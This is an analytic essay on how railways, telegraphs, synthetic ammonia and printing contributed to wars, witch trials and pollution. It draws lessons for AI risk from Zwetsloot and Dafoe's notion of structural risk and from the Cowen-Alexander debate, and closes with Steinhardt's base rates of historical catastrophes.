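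A defender of these technologies can also blame the fuel instead of the machines. Electricity from wind or sunlight does the same work as electricity from coal, and electric motors can replace most petrol engines, so electricity is part of the remedy as well as the cause. Investors put $2.1 trillion into clean energy in 2025, about twice what they put into fossil fuels. But the record is of how people have used these technologies, and fossil fuels still supply more than 80% of the world's energy. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's, and UNEP attributes the increase to higher demand for electricity and a return to coal.

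## Railways, telegraphs and industrial chemistry in war

Climate change was an unintended effect of burning coal, but governments chose to fight the wars in which they used railways, telegraphs and explosives. That makes it harder to say how much of the harm was due to the technology, which can make wars more likely or larger.

The expected number of deaths from war is the chance of a war multiplied by the deaths if it happens, so a technology that raises both multiplies the two increases. Suppose it raises the chance of a great war in some decade from 20% to 30% and doubles the deaths from 5 million to 10 million. Expected deaths then triple, from 1 million to 3 million. The two effects can also work against each other, because a technology that makes war more destructive may deter governments from starting one.

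### Railways and the size of armies

Before railways, armies needed wagons to carry ammunition, and a large army could not carry much of its own food. Most armies took food from the land they crossed, which limited their size, and a big army that stopped moving soon ran out of food. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage argue in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014) that railways removed this limit and that the telegraph made it possible to command the much larger forces that resulted. They collected figures on the forces of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000.

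| Century | Average forces of a great power at war | Share of its population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2.76 million | 3.4% |

In the working-paper version of the study, Onorato and colleagues compare each country's wartime forces with its own in other periods. Forces were on average about 2 million larger after 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways during a campaign in Italy. They find no comparable jump after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with creating the mass army. Each extra 1,000 kilometres of track is associated with about 44,000 more troops. After accounting for track length, the jump after 1859 shrinks to about 220,000, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

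Causation could run the other way if states that wanted large armies built more railways. To argue against this, the study relies on earlier research by Dan Bogart, who found that governments expecting war tended to take over railways but, with few exceptions, did not lay more track. A bigger difficulty is that the two world wars account for most of the growth in armies, and the results change when both are left out. The table also shows that the share of the population under arms rose only in the twentieth century, although armies had used railways for the last four decades of the nineteenth. Railways probably made mass armies possible without being enough to produce them. Similarly, Onorato and colleagues find that nationalism, which they measure by literacy, was associated with larger armies mainly in countries that already had extensive railways.

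In 1866 Prussia had five railway lines to its frontier with Austria, while Austria had one, so the Prussians could assemble much faster. In 1870 Prussia and its German allies sent thirteen corps towards France on nine lines and moved nearly half a million men in 11 days, according to HistoryNet. The French railways could not match the German ones. According to Derrick's talk at Britain's National Archives, *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, 462,000 German soldiers faced only 270,000 French, and poor organisation cost France another 100,000 as stragglers.

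The other powers responded by building more railways. Europe's network tripled in length between 1870 and 1914, to 180,000 miles. Derrick quotes the military historian Martin van Creveld, who put the capacity of a double-track line at 12 trains a day in 1870 and 60 a day just before the First World War.

The best figures for August 1914 come from scattered sources. *Railroads During Mobilization-5* reports that 563 trains a day, each with 54 cars, crossed the Rhine in the German deployment. The Evening Post's *German Mobilisation* (1914) repeats a German newspaper's count. *War by train timetable*, by paulham, gives the historian David Stevenson's totals for France and Britain, and Rauchensteiner's *The First World War* compares Austria-Hungary with Russia.

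| Country | Movement by rail in 1914 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.07 million men, 118,000 horses and 400,000 tons of material by mid-August | *Railroads During Mobilization-5* |
| Germany | 5,000 trains carrying 2 million men west in 19 days | Evening Post |
| France | 10,000 trains needed to mobilise | paulham |
| Britain | 1,000 trains needed to mobilise | paulham |
| Austria-Hungary | 153 trains a day to the deployment zones | Rauchensteiner |
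| Russia | 260 or more trains a day | Rauchensteiner |

Both German counts are about two million men. The Russian figure is a misleading guide to speed because Russian troops had much further to travel. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Russia needed a month or more to concentrate its army, at least twice as long as Germany and Austria-Hungary did.

### Supply beyond the railhead

Trains could take an army only as far as the railhead, the point where usable track ended. Van Creveld's *Supplying War* (1977) argues that this limit mattered more than military historians had recognised, and that armies went on living largely off the land until 1914. According to Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"*, the Germans who invaded France took most of their food from the countryside but could not forage for shells or spare parts. Railways are slow to build and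 easy to wreck, so an army that depended on them had more trouble with supplies the further it advanced.

The German army ran into this problem within weeks. Belgian railway workers sabotaged their own network to delay it, and by the Battle of the Marne in September 1914 its leading divisions were up to 100 miles ahead of their railheads, according to Brewminate. Beyond the railhead, supplies travelled by light railway, horse-drawn wagon, a few lorries and finally on soldiers' backs. According to 1914-1918-online's *Transportation and logistics*, the British later sent up twenty rail wagons a day for each division, including five of food for the men and ten of fodder, oats and petrol for the horses and vehicles that hauled everything else.

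In *Supplying War*, a review for the fortieth anniversary of van Creveld's book, Davie criticizes the book for leaving out the American Civil War, the largest conflict between Napoleon and 1914 and one in which railways were important. The historian John Lynn also calls the exclusion of American experience idiosyncratic and thinks it probably distorts some of the conclusions.

Van Creveld's account, if correct, is compatible with the figures on army size. Railways determined how many men a state could assemble and keep in one place, but they gave much less help to an army advancing into enemy territory. In the autumn of 1914, the Western Front settled between two trunk railways, one on each side. Each side could now supply millions of men all year round, and defenders could bring up reinforcements by train faster than attackers could advance on foot. The British army fired 3.4 million tonnes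 of artillery ammunition in France and Belgium during the war. Its rate of fire rose steeply from the spring of 1917, after it reorganised supply lines that had nearly broken down during the Battle of the Somme.

Railways made the First World War much larger, and probably longer. But the Napoleonic Wars killed several million people without railways, so it would be wrong to attribute every death in a war that used railways to them.

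### Did timetables force war in 1914?

Railways may also have made war more likely. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". He argued that armies of millions could move only by rail, and that nobody could improvise a railway plan on that scale. Once the first trains left, the rest had to follow in order. A government that stopped halfway would have its army scattered along the tracks while its enemy's finished assembling.

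Some of the evidence from 1914 supports him. According to a National Archives blog post on mobilisation, every power's planners ruled out improvisation and became bound by their timetables. When Russia considered mobilising only against Austria-Hungary, its generals objected that this would disrupt the plan for mobilising against Germany as well.

Germany's plan was the most dangerous because it combined mobilisation with invasion. German planners expected to fight France and Russia at once, so they meant to defeat France first, by marching through Belgium, and then send the army east before Russia was ready. The plan required them to seize Liège, a Belgian city and railway junction ringed by forts, within days. Russian leaders could see their own mobilisation as a precaution, since their troops could wait behind the frontier, but each day of it left Germany less time to defeat France.

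On 1 August 1914, shortly after Germany ordered general mobilisation, a telegram from its ambassador in London seemed to offer British neutrality if Germany left France alone. Kaiser Wilhelm II told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. Later that evening another telegram showed that the ambassador had misunderstood the British, and the Kaiser let the original plan go ahead.

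Moltke may have been wrong, so his answer does not prove Taylor's claim. Hermann von Staabs, who had run the German army's railway section, argued in a 1920s book that his staff could have moved four of the seven armies in the west to the east by mid-August. The army had also kept a separate plan for deploying in the east until 1913, when the general staff stopped updating it. The rigidity of 1914 was therefore partly the result of a choice the generals had made a year earlier, and civilian leaders had never insisted on an alternative.

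Governments had also stopped short of war in earlier crises. Austria-Hungary and Russia both kept extra troops under arms during the Balkan crisis of 1912–13 and stood many of them down in the spring. France and Germany avoided war over Morocco in 1911, though they already had mass armies and detailed railway plans. If timetables had made war unavoidable once a crisis began, at least one of these crises should have ended in war.

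Other explanations compete with Taylor's. Derrick suggests that the alliances caused the war and the railways were a catalyst. Van Evera, in *The Cult of the Offensive*, blames a widespread belief among soldiers and civilians that attackers had the advantage, which led to plans that needed speed. On this view, generals misread the technology, since railways and machine guns turned out to favour the defence. Other historians hold that Germany wanted the war, or at least knowingly risked it. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls the picture of an accidental war mistaken, but Barbara Tuchman's version of it valuable during the Cuban missile crisis. According to an introduction to a forum on the subject by H-Diplo/ISSF, a network of historians, the argument is unlikely ever to be settled.

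Stevenson's *War by timetable?* (1999) examines Taylor's claim and covers the railway race before 1914 as well as the crisis itself. The race is probably the better place to look for the influence of railways on the outbreak of war. Mitchell's *The Great Train Race* (1992) concludes that European railways did not lead directly to war but did increase the pace of international competition. For example, Derrick describes French and Belgian observers watching nervously as Germany built very long platforms in quiet villages near their borders. A village has little use for a platform long enough to unload a battalion except in war, but such a platform is useful for both defence and attack.

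The competition also affected the timing of the war. France lent Russia money on condition that it built railways towards the German frontier, and German generals expected that by about 1917 Russia would mobilise too quickly for their plan to work. This gave German leaders a reason to prefer war in 1914 to war three years later, and some generals argued that if war was coming, it should come soon. It is impossible to measure how much this raised the chance of war, but it probably mattered less than the alliances or Germany's willingness to take risks, and more than any timetable.

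### Telegraphs and diplomatic crises

Before the telegraph, a government needed at least several weeks to consult an ambassador across an ocean, so ambassadors often had to make decisions themselves. In *Under the Wire* (2003), the historian David Paull Nickles argues that the telegraph shifted these decisions to foreign ministries at home. It also sped up crises, leaving officials less time to deliberate and the public less time to calm down.

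Slow communication may have helped Britain and the United States avoid war in 1861. That November, during the American Civil War, an American warship stopped a British mail steamer, the *Trent*, and seized two Confederate envoys. The first transatlantic cable had failed in 1858 and nobody had replaced it, so the news took nearly three weeks to reach London. Britain drafted an angry demand, softened it, and sent it by ship. By the time President Lincoln's cabinet agreed to release the men, seven weeks had passed since their capture and tempers had cooled somewhat. But Lincoln's government also had a strong reason to avoid a second war, and might have released them even if the demand had come by telegram.

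The Franco-Prussian War began much more quickly. In July 1870 a relative of King Wilhelm of Prussia gave up his candidacy for the Spanish throne after French protests. The French foreign minister then telegraphed his ambassador to seek a further promise that the king would never support such a candidacy again. The ambassador asked the king for this at Ems on 13 July, and the king politely refused. An aide telegraphed an account to Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian prime minister, who cut it so that the refusal read like an insult and gave it to the press the same evening. France declared war six days later.

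The episode illustrates both of Nickles's arguments. An ambassador without a telegraph might have treated the end of the candidacy as a success and stopped there, and the angry French had little time to find out what the king had actually said. But the telegraph contributed less than the speed of events suggests. Trains could have carried the aide's report to Berlin within about a day, and Bismarck could have edited a letter just as easily. He was ready to provoke France, and the French government accepted the provocation.

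In July 1914 telegrams carried both threats and attempts to avoid war. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept an ultimatum and then declared war by telegram. On 29 July the tsar approved general mobilisation, but cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser. His ministers and generals persuaded him to restore it the next day. The British foreign secretary used the telegraph to propose a conference of four powers, which Germany declined. On 30 July the German chancellor urged restraint on Vienna while Moltke urged it to mobilise. *Germany Military Railways At War* reports that Germany ordered mobilisation at 5 p.m. on 1 August and that its ambassador in Russia had delivered a declaration of war by 7:10 p.m.

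Rapid communication gave leaders more chances to negotiate. The tsar's order shows that a message could interrupt a mobilisation, and without the telegraph the governments could not have attempted a conference. Slow communication can also be dangerous. The United States declared war on Britain in June 1812, two days after the British government announced that it would withdraw trade restrictions that were a main American grievance. If the news had crossed the Atlantic in hours, there might have been no war. The Battle of New Orleans was fought in January 1815, two weeks after diplomats in Europe had signed the peace treaty.

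The telegraph therefore changed the speed of crises but had no clear effect on how often they ended in war. It was probably harmful when leaders faced a military deadline, as in 1914, because faster messages meant they had to make more decisions before the deadline expired. Without such a deadline, a government could wait before replying.

### Ammonia, explosives and chlorine

The Haber-Bosch process makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Farmers use ammonia to fertilize crops, and factories can turn it into explosives. Nitrogen makes up almost four-fifths of air, but its atoms are bound tightly in pairs, and most plants and chemical works cannot use it in that form. The German chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated a workable method in 1909, and Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, turned it into an industrial process. The first large plant opened at Oppau in 1913.

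The process worked like this:

1. Workers passed steam over red-hot coke, which gave hydrogen and carbon monoxide: C + H₂O → CO + H₂.
2. The carbon monoxide reacted with more steam, giving more hydrogen: CO + H₂O → CO₂ + H₂. The plant then washed out the carbon dioxide.
3. The plant took nitrogen from the air by removing the oxygen.
4. Compressors squeezed one part nitrogen and three parts hydrogen to about 200 times atmospheric pressure. The mixture then passed over an iron catalyst at around 500°C, where some of it became ammonia: N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃.
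5. The plant removed the ammonia and sent the remaining gas round again, since only a small part reacted on each pass.

The conditions in the fourth step are a compromise between speed and yield. High pressure favours ammonia, because four molecules of gas become two. Heat speeds up the reaction but also breaks ammonia apart, so a plant that runs too hot ends up with very little. The catalyst makes the reaction fast enough to be useful at a temperature where enough ammonia survives.

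To make explosives, factories then burned ammonia in air over another catalyst. This produced nitrogen oxides, which dissolve in water to form nitric acid. Nitric acid reacts with toluene to make TNT, with cotton to make the propellant for shells and bullets, and with more ammonia to make ammonium nitrate, which is both a fertiliser and an explosive.

Before 1914 Germany made most of its nitric acid from sodium nitrate mined in Chile. The British navy cut off this supply at the start of the war. Armies then used far more shells than anyone had planned for. Every major power suffered supply crises such as the shell shortages of 1915 (1914-1918-online). German nitrate stocks would probably have run out within about a year. Bosch promised the government that BASF would convert ammonia into nitric acid on a large scale, and its Oppau plant was doing so by May 1915. A much larger plant opened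 at Leuna in 1917.

Without synthetic ammonia, Germany might have had to seek peace years earlier, but it is hard to be sure because it had other sources of nitrogen. It made calcium cyanamide, whose production also captures nitrogen from the air, and recovered ammonia from coke ovens. The government would presumably have expanded both. Germany's enemies fought the whole war mainly on Chilean nitrate, so synthetic ammonia increased one side's capacity to fight. Germany also had to divide its nitrogen between shells and fertilizer, and poorer harvests added to the hunger in its cities.

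The same industry produced poison gas. Chemical companies already made chlorine in bulk and stored it as a liquid in steel cylinders. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 of these cylinders, and the wind carried the gas over French and Algerian soldiers. Chlorine forms acid in the lungs and suffocates people who breathe enough of it. Estimates of the death toll range from about 1,000 to 5,000. Haber, who had organised the project, supervised at the front.

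The soldiers fled and left a gap several kilometres wide, but the Germans had too few reserves to exploit it. British troops used chlorine at Loos five months later. Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers during the war, about 1% of military deaths. It became a symbol of industrial killing, but explosive shells killed many times as many men.

Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in *Nature Geoscience* in 2008 that munitions made using the Haber-Bosch process had contributed to 100 to 150 million deaths. They also estimated that fertiliser made with it fed nearly half of the world's population, or about three billion people.

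The estimate of deaths is too high to measure the deaths the process caused. It is about the size of common totals for everyone who died in the wars of the twentieth century, including victims of hunger, disease and mass murder. Many soldiers were also killed by munitions made with Chilean nitrate. The figure is better understood as the number of people who died in wars where munitions made using the process played some part. The number who would have lived if Haber and Bosch had failed is certainly smaller, though nobody has a reliable estimate of it. The same caution applies to the benefit, because people would have grown some of the food in other ways.

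### Structural risk

Railways, telegraphs and ammonia plants mostly worked as designed, and many of the people who used them for war believed they were defending their country. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the usual ways of classifying technological dangers miss cases like these. Analysts tend to look for misuse, in which someone uses a technology unethically, or accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add structural risk, in which a technology changes people's circumstances so that even competent, well-meaning decision-makers have reason to take dangerous steps. Their example is the railways of 1914, though they acknowledge that historians still debate how far these contributed to the war.

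They suggest testing for structural risk by imagining that one person or organisation had behaved differently. If the danger would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural. They compare such a risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

The July crisis only partly passes this test. If Germany had restrained Austria-Hungary in July 1914, there might have been no war that summer, so the behaviour of one government mattered a great deal. But the competing alliances, mobilisation plans and fears about 1917 would have remained, and another crisis could have started a war. A single power that gave up its military railways would only have made itself easier to invade.

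Gas and explosives involved more deliberate harm. The German generals who approved the attack at Ypres knew what chlorine would do, so the attack is a clear case of misuse. Britain's response was more structural, because its commanders thought they could not let the enemy keep a weapon that Britain lacked. Ammonia production and wartime rivalry influenced each other. BASF had built its Oppau plant to make fertiliser, but during the war the plant switched to supplying explosives production, and wartime funding paid for another plant at Leuna. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that analysts should look for influence in both directions.

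In all these cases, inventions without goals changed what rival states could do and what they had reason to do. A state that could assemble two million men in a fortnight had to worry about neighbours who could do the same. The wars were human choices, but this is only partly reassuring about AI, because human rivalry persists and AI could amplify it in much the same way without having any goals.

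Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of nuclear deterrence, which requires each state to be able to strike back after an attack. AI might help a state find its rival's missiles and submarines by processing far more data than people can. A state that feared losing its weapons would then have reason to use them early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. They say it remains to be seen whether this scenario is plausible. If it is, the history of railways is more relevant to it than to a scenario in which people lose control of AI, because the nuclear scenario depends on how governments respond to one another.

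States can sometimes change the structure together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol and the 1972 US-Soviet treaty limiting missile defences, though the United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002. Attempts to ban gas had similarly mixed results. An 1899 declaration banned shells designed to spread poison gas, but Germany got round its wording at Ypres by releasing gas from cylinders. Governments banned the use of gas in war again in 1925. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held large stocks and did not use them against each other's armies, though fear of retaliation probably restrained them more than the ban did.

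## Printing and religious violence in early modern Europe

Railways and telegraphs affected wars within a few decades of their invention, but printing took far longer. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450, and the worst wars between Catholics and Protestants came more than a century later. The argument connecting them is that movable type made pamphlets cheap, that pamphlets spread the Reformation, the movement that broke with the Roman Catholic Church and founded the Protestant churches, and that this divided Europe into hostile religious camps, which went to war. The evidence is strong for the early steps but weak for the claim that religious division led to war.

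### Cheap pamphlets

Scribes had to copy every book by hand, whereas a printer could assemble a page from reusable metal letters and print hundreds of copies, so each extra copy cost little more than its paper. In an article for LSE, the economist Jeremiah Dittmar and the data scientist Skipper Seabold report that book prices fell by 2.4% a year for over a century after Gutenberg, or by 1.7% after adjusting for content and format. At those rates, prices would fall by about 91% and 82% over a hundred years.

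Estimates of early print output differ widely. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) gives nearly eight million books by 1500, while *What is an Incunabulum?* gives about 20 million volumes for the first fifty years of printing. The Catholic Church was one of printers' biggest early customers. Its orders included indulgences, certificates that promised relief from punishment for sins.

In 1517 Martin Luther, a German friar and professor, attacked the sale of indulgences in his Ninety-five Theses, and printers in several cities soon published them. Over the next three years his 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies. A typical Reformation pamphlet had about eight pages, so it was cheap and easy to hide. Most people could not read, but preachers read pamphlets aloud, and pedlars sold illustrated sheets that mocked the pope. Because transport was expensive and there was no copyright,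 printers usually reprinted popular works locally instead of shipping them from other cities. People who lived near a press therefore had much better access to new ideas.

### Presses, competition and the Reformation

Rubin, an economist, tested whether cities that had a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. In a simple comparison across Europe, cities with presses were less likely to do so, partly because printers settled in large cities, which were less likely to convert, other things being equal. When he adjusted only for population and for whether a city governed itself under the Holy Roman Emperor, the estimated effect of a press became positive but was not statistically significant.

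Cities that wanted books may also have been more open to religious reform, whether or not they had a press. To separate the effect of printing from that openness, Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz as an instrument, a variable that affects whether a city had a press but should not affect its religion in any other way. Printing spread outwards from Mainz, so nearer cities tended to get presses earlier. Rubin could then compare cities using only the differences in printing that distance predicts. He also adjusted for distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where Luther and the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli preached.

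By this method, a city with a press by 1500 was 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530, 43.6 points in 1560 and 28.7 points in 1600. The published version of the paper, Rubin (2014), gives the effect in 1600 as at least 29 points. The decline suggests that an early press helped a city convert, while politics and the later spread of printing had more influence on whether it stayed Protestant. These estimates are valid only if distance from Mainz affected religion solely through printing, which is plausible after Rubin's adjustments but can't be proved.

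*Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2015) studies competition among printers rather than the presence of a press. It classifies religious works as Protestant or Catholic by the wording of their titles. It finds that cities with more competing printers in 1517 went on to produce more Protestant works and were more likely to pass Reformation laws, which set up public schools and welfare services as well as changing worship. Competition mattered most where city governments had the least independence from feudal lords.

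Popular demand for Protestant books could have attracted more printers, which would make competition a result of the Reformation's appeal. To rule this out, *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019) uses the deaths of printers, which could open a local market to newcomers and whose timing had little to do with the neighbours' religious views. The results held. An additional printing firm also cut a city's book prices by 25%, which gave printers who could no longer compete on price a reason to offer something different. Many of them printed for both sides. Johann Schott of Strasbourg successfully published one of Luther's tracts in 1520 and was printing the pope's condemnation of Luther a few weeks later.

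These studies compare cities in a Europe that already had printing, so they cannot show what would have happened without it. Cities without a press still received pamphlets and preachers from elsewhere, so the comparison could understate the total effect of printing. But religious revolt did not require a press. The Bohemian reformer Jan Hus attacked indulgences a century before Luther, and after the Church burned him in 1415, his followers fought off several crusades. Rubin himself says that the Reformation had several causes, including the Ottoman threat, which led the emperor and the pope to make concessions to the reformers.

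Germany may also be a special case, since the historians Pettegree and Hall doubt that the German pattern, in which Protestants dominated the presses during Luther's early years, applies elsewhere. Pettegree's *Print and the Reformation* describes how the Reformation in turn transformed the book market and book design, beginning with Luther's partnership with the artist Lucas Cranach in Wittenberg.

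### Printed manuals and witch trials

The historian Brian Levack estimates that European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and executed about 45,000. Belief in witches was centuries old, so it cannot explain why large-scale trials began when they did.

Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao (2024), in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, argue that witch-hunting spread as a new idea that came with instructions for carrying it out. The inquisitor Heinrich Kramer first published the best-known manual, the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"), in the 1480s. It presented witches as conspiring with the devil and explained how to interrogate and convict them. Doten-Snitker and her colleagues compared the dates of trials in hundreds of Central European cities with the publication dates of such manuals. Trials became more likely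 after new editions appeared and after neighbouring cities began holding them.

Printers may have reissued the manual because interest in witches was already growing, in which case the new editions were partly a result of that interest, not only a cause of it. Printers issued few if any editions between the 1520s and the 1570s and resumed as trials were increasing, which fits either explanation.

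In *Witch Trials*, the economists Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ propose a rival cause, arguing that Catholic and Protestant churches competed for followers by prosecuting witches, much as politicians campaign hardest in marginal seats. Their data cover more than 43,000 people tried in 21 countries and more than 400 conflicts between Catholics and Protestants. Trials were more common where the two churches competed more intensely, while weather, income and the strength of the state made no important difference.

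Printed manuals and religious rivalry could both have contributed to witch-hunting, because a manual can show a court how to hunt witches while rivalry gives it a reason to. If printing helped to spread the Reformation, it also contributed indirectly to that rivalry. But printers published critics of witch-hunting too, including the physician Johann Weyer in 1563 and the Jesuit Friedrich Spee in 1631.

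### The causes and toll of the Thirty Years' War

Pamphlets contributed to violence in Germany within a decade of Luther's theses. During the Peasants' War of 1524–25, rebels printed about 25,000 copies of their demands, the Twelve Articles, which cited the Bible against serfdom. Luther first urged both sides to make peace and then published a tract telling the lords to kill the rebels. Up to 100,000 people died in the war.

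The Thirty Years' War (1618–48) was far deadlier. Estimates usually range from 4.5 to 8 million deaths, most of them in the Holy Roman Empire, a federation of several hundred territories that covered most of Central Europe. The Empire's population fell by an estimated 15% to more than a third.

Religious division was one of the causes of the Thirty Years' War. Protestant nobles in Bohemia rebelled in 1618 because they believed that their Catholic king, Ferdinand of Habsburg, was violating their right to worship. Print also sustained hatred once the fighting began. After Catholic troops sacked Magdeburg in 1631 and killed about 20,000 people, printers published some 200 pamphlets about it within a year.

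The Empire's constitution turned the rebellion into a wider war. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 had let each prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his own territory. The treaty left out Calvinism, which later spread to several territories, and did not settle who owned the church lands that Protestants had seized. The institutions for resolving such disputes had stopped working by 1608, when Protestant princes walked out of the imperial assembly. Protestant and Catholic princes then formed rival military alliances, and in 1619 the Bohemians replaced Ferdinand with a Calvinist prince from the Rhineland.

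Dynastic rivalry, as well as religion, kept the war going, and alliances crossed religious lines. Catholic France feared the Habsburgs, who ruled both Austria and Spain, so it paid Lutheran Sweden to fight the emperor and declared war on Catholic Spain in 1635. Lutheran Saxony had helped the Catholic emperor crush the Bohemians in 1620.

Hunger and disease caused most of the deaths. Local records suggest that soldiers directly killed fewer than 3% of the civilians who died, while plague killed almost two-thirds and starvation about an eighth. The war made both worse, since armies took food from the countryside and spread infections, but plague had killed large numbers of Europeans long before the printing press.

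### The share that belongs to printing

No study estimates how much printing raised the chance of the Thirty Years' War. A calculation with invented numbers shows why the effect was probably modest even if printing mattered a great deal to the Reformation. Suppose that a lasting religious split had a 90% chance with printing and a 50% chance without it. Suppose also that a war on this scale had a 70% chance in a divided Europe and a 40% chance in a united one. The chance of war is then:

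- With printing: 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67%
- Without printing: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%

Printing raises the probability of war by 12 percentage points. It raises the probability of the religious split by 40 points, and the split raises the probability of war by 30 points (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12). Each uncertain step between printing and the war shrinks the effect, and there are several such steps.

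The evidence therefore supports a substantial role for printing in the spread of Protestantism, a plausible one in the witch trials, and a smaller, unmeasured one in the war. Printing is better described as amplifying the war than as causing it, as with the railways in 1914. The calculation leaves out other ways printing may have affected the war, such as through Magdeburg's pamphlets.

### Cowen and Alexander on unforeseeable effects

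The economist Tyler Cowen uses printing to argue against confident forecasts about AI. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he writes that nobody at the start of the printing or fossil-fuel eras had much idea of the changes to come, and he expects people today to do no better with AI. He concludes that every specific long-term scenario, including human extinction, is unlikely, and that "radical agnosticism is the correct response".

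Cowen adds that destruction is easier to describe than the ways a complicated society might hold together, so people who argue about the future for long enough will talk themselves into pessimism. He also thinks stopping isn't an option, because the unusual stability of recent decades is ending anyway. He doesn't claim that AI will be harmless, and he supports work on making it safe and has funded some of it. He counts the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao among the consequences of printing, but thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press.

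In his Astral Codex Ten reply, Alexander accuses Cowen of the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", which is reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". Besides the appeal to base rates, he considers two ways to rescue the argument. One is that extinction is one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is about 1%. But the outcomes are not equally likely, and anyone could lower the estimate by listing more of them. The other is that a danger counts as zero until somebody proves it. Alexander compares this to doctors saying early in the Covid-19 pandemic that there was no evidence the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

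Alexander is right that ignorance does not justify a low estimate, but his rule that a person with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a 50% chance has a similar problem. Extinction, lasting prosperity and permanent stagnation cannot all have a 50% chance, because at most one of them can happen. Cowen could reply that extinction is an extreme outcome and should start well below 50%. That is reasonable, but it is a claim about probabilities that needs its own defence, and Cowen gives no figure, only calling extinction "a distant possibility".

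His conclusion that we should "take the plunge" also relies on a forecast. It makes sense if the chance of extinction is small, but not if it is anywhere near Alexander's 33%. The comparison with printing assumes that the chance is small, since people can look back and judge that the press was worth the harm it caused only because it did not kill everyone.

Cowen also overstates how little people foresaw. In 1486, three decades before Luther's theses, the archbishop of Mainz set up a commission to censor books translated into German. In 1515 Pope Leo X ordered printers to get the Church's approval before publishing anything. Both men saw that printing could spread heresy, although neither could have predicted Luther's success or a war in 1618. People may therefore be able to identify the kind of harm a technology could do long before they can estimate how large the harm will be or when it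 will happen.

### Harms that come a century late

The main episodes of violence that people connect with printing began long after Gutenberg's invention.

| Episode | Years after 1450 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Peasants' War, from 1524 | 74 | Up to 100,000 |
| French Wars of Religion, from 1562 | 112 | 2–4 million |
| Most intense witch trials, about 1560–1630 | 110–180 | Most of about 45,000 executions |
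| Thirty Years' War, from 1618 | 168 | 4.5–8 million |

Better measurements could have revealed the harm from leaded petrol earlier, but not the harm from printing, because in 1500, fifty years after Gutenberg, the religious wars had not begun. An observer then would have seen cheaper books and a Church that was pleased to buy from printers. The internet is now at about the stage that printing had reached in 1480, more than forty years before the Peasants' War.

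A long delay also gives people time to prevent the harm. The Peace of Augsburg kept the Holy Roman Empire largely at peace for six decades, and better institutions might have prolonged that peace. In the 1520s, by contrast, Luther's ideas spread faster than the authorities could respond.

Delay also makes it harder to tell which harms printing caused. By 1618 printing had influenced almost all of European public life, but so had many other changes since 1450. Counting only harms with a clear cause leaves out most of the delayed ones, but a forecaster who includes every later disaster that involved print could attribute any war since to printing. The same problem affects the benefits, because the schools and scientific discoveries that people credit to printing also had many other causes.

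## Recounting the record with wars, environmental harm and near misses

The earlier calculations counted existential catastrophes and found none. Counting wars and pollution as well requires deciding how many deaths an event must cause to be included and how much a technology must have contributed to it. Both choices change the result a great deal, so it is best to make them before looking at any particular technology and to start from a list of disasters compiled for another purpose.

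### The deadliest events since 1500

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, provides such a list in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He wrote a program that combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. Seventeen of them were mass-casualty events, killing at least 1% in less than ten years.

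Eleven of the 17 happened after 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. He calculates the rate from 1500 because earlier records are patchy. The recorded rate still jumps in the 1900s, even for famines, which should have become rarer as technology improved. He suspects the jump occurred because people wrote more down.

A draft of the study, Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, gives the toll of each event. These are the eleven since 1500:

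| Event | Years | Deaths | Share of the world's people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 1939–45 | 70 million | 3.1% |
| Spanish flu | 1918–20 | 41 million | 2.2% |
| Cocoliztli epidemic, Mexico | 1545–48 | 9 million | 1.7% |
| Deccan famine, India | 1630–32 | 7 million | 1.4% |
| Famines in east-central China | 1907–11 | 22 million | 1.3% |
| Smallpox in Mexico | 1519–20 | 6 million | 1.3% |
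| Bengal famine | 1769–73 | 10 million | 1.2% |
| Famines in India, China, Brazil and elsewhere | 1876–79 | 17 million | 1.2% |
| Chalisa famine, India | 1783–84 | 11 million | 1.2% |
| Doji bara famine, India | 1789–93 | 11 million | 1.2% |
| First World War | 1914–18 | 20 million | 1.1% |

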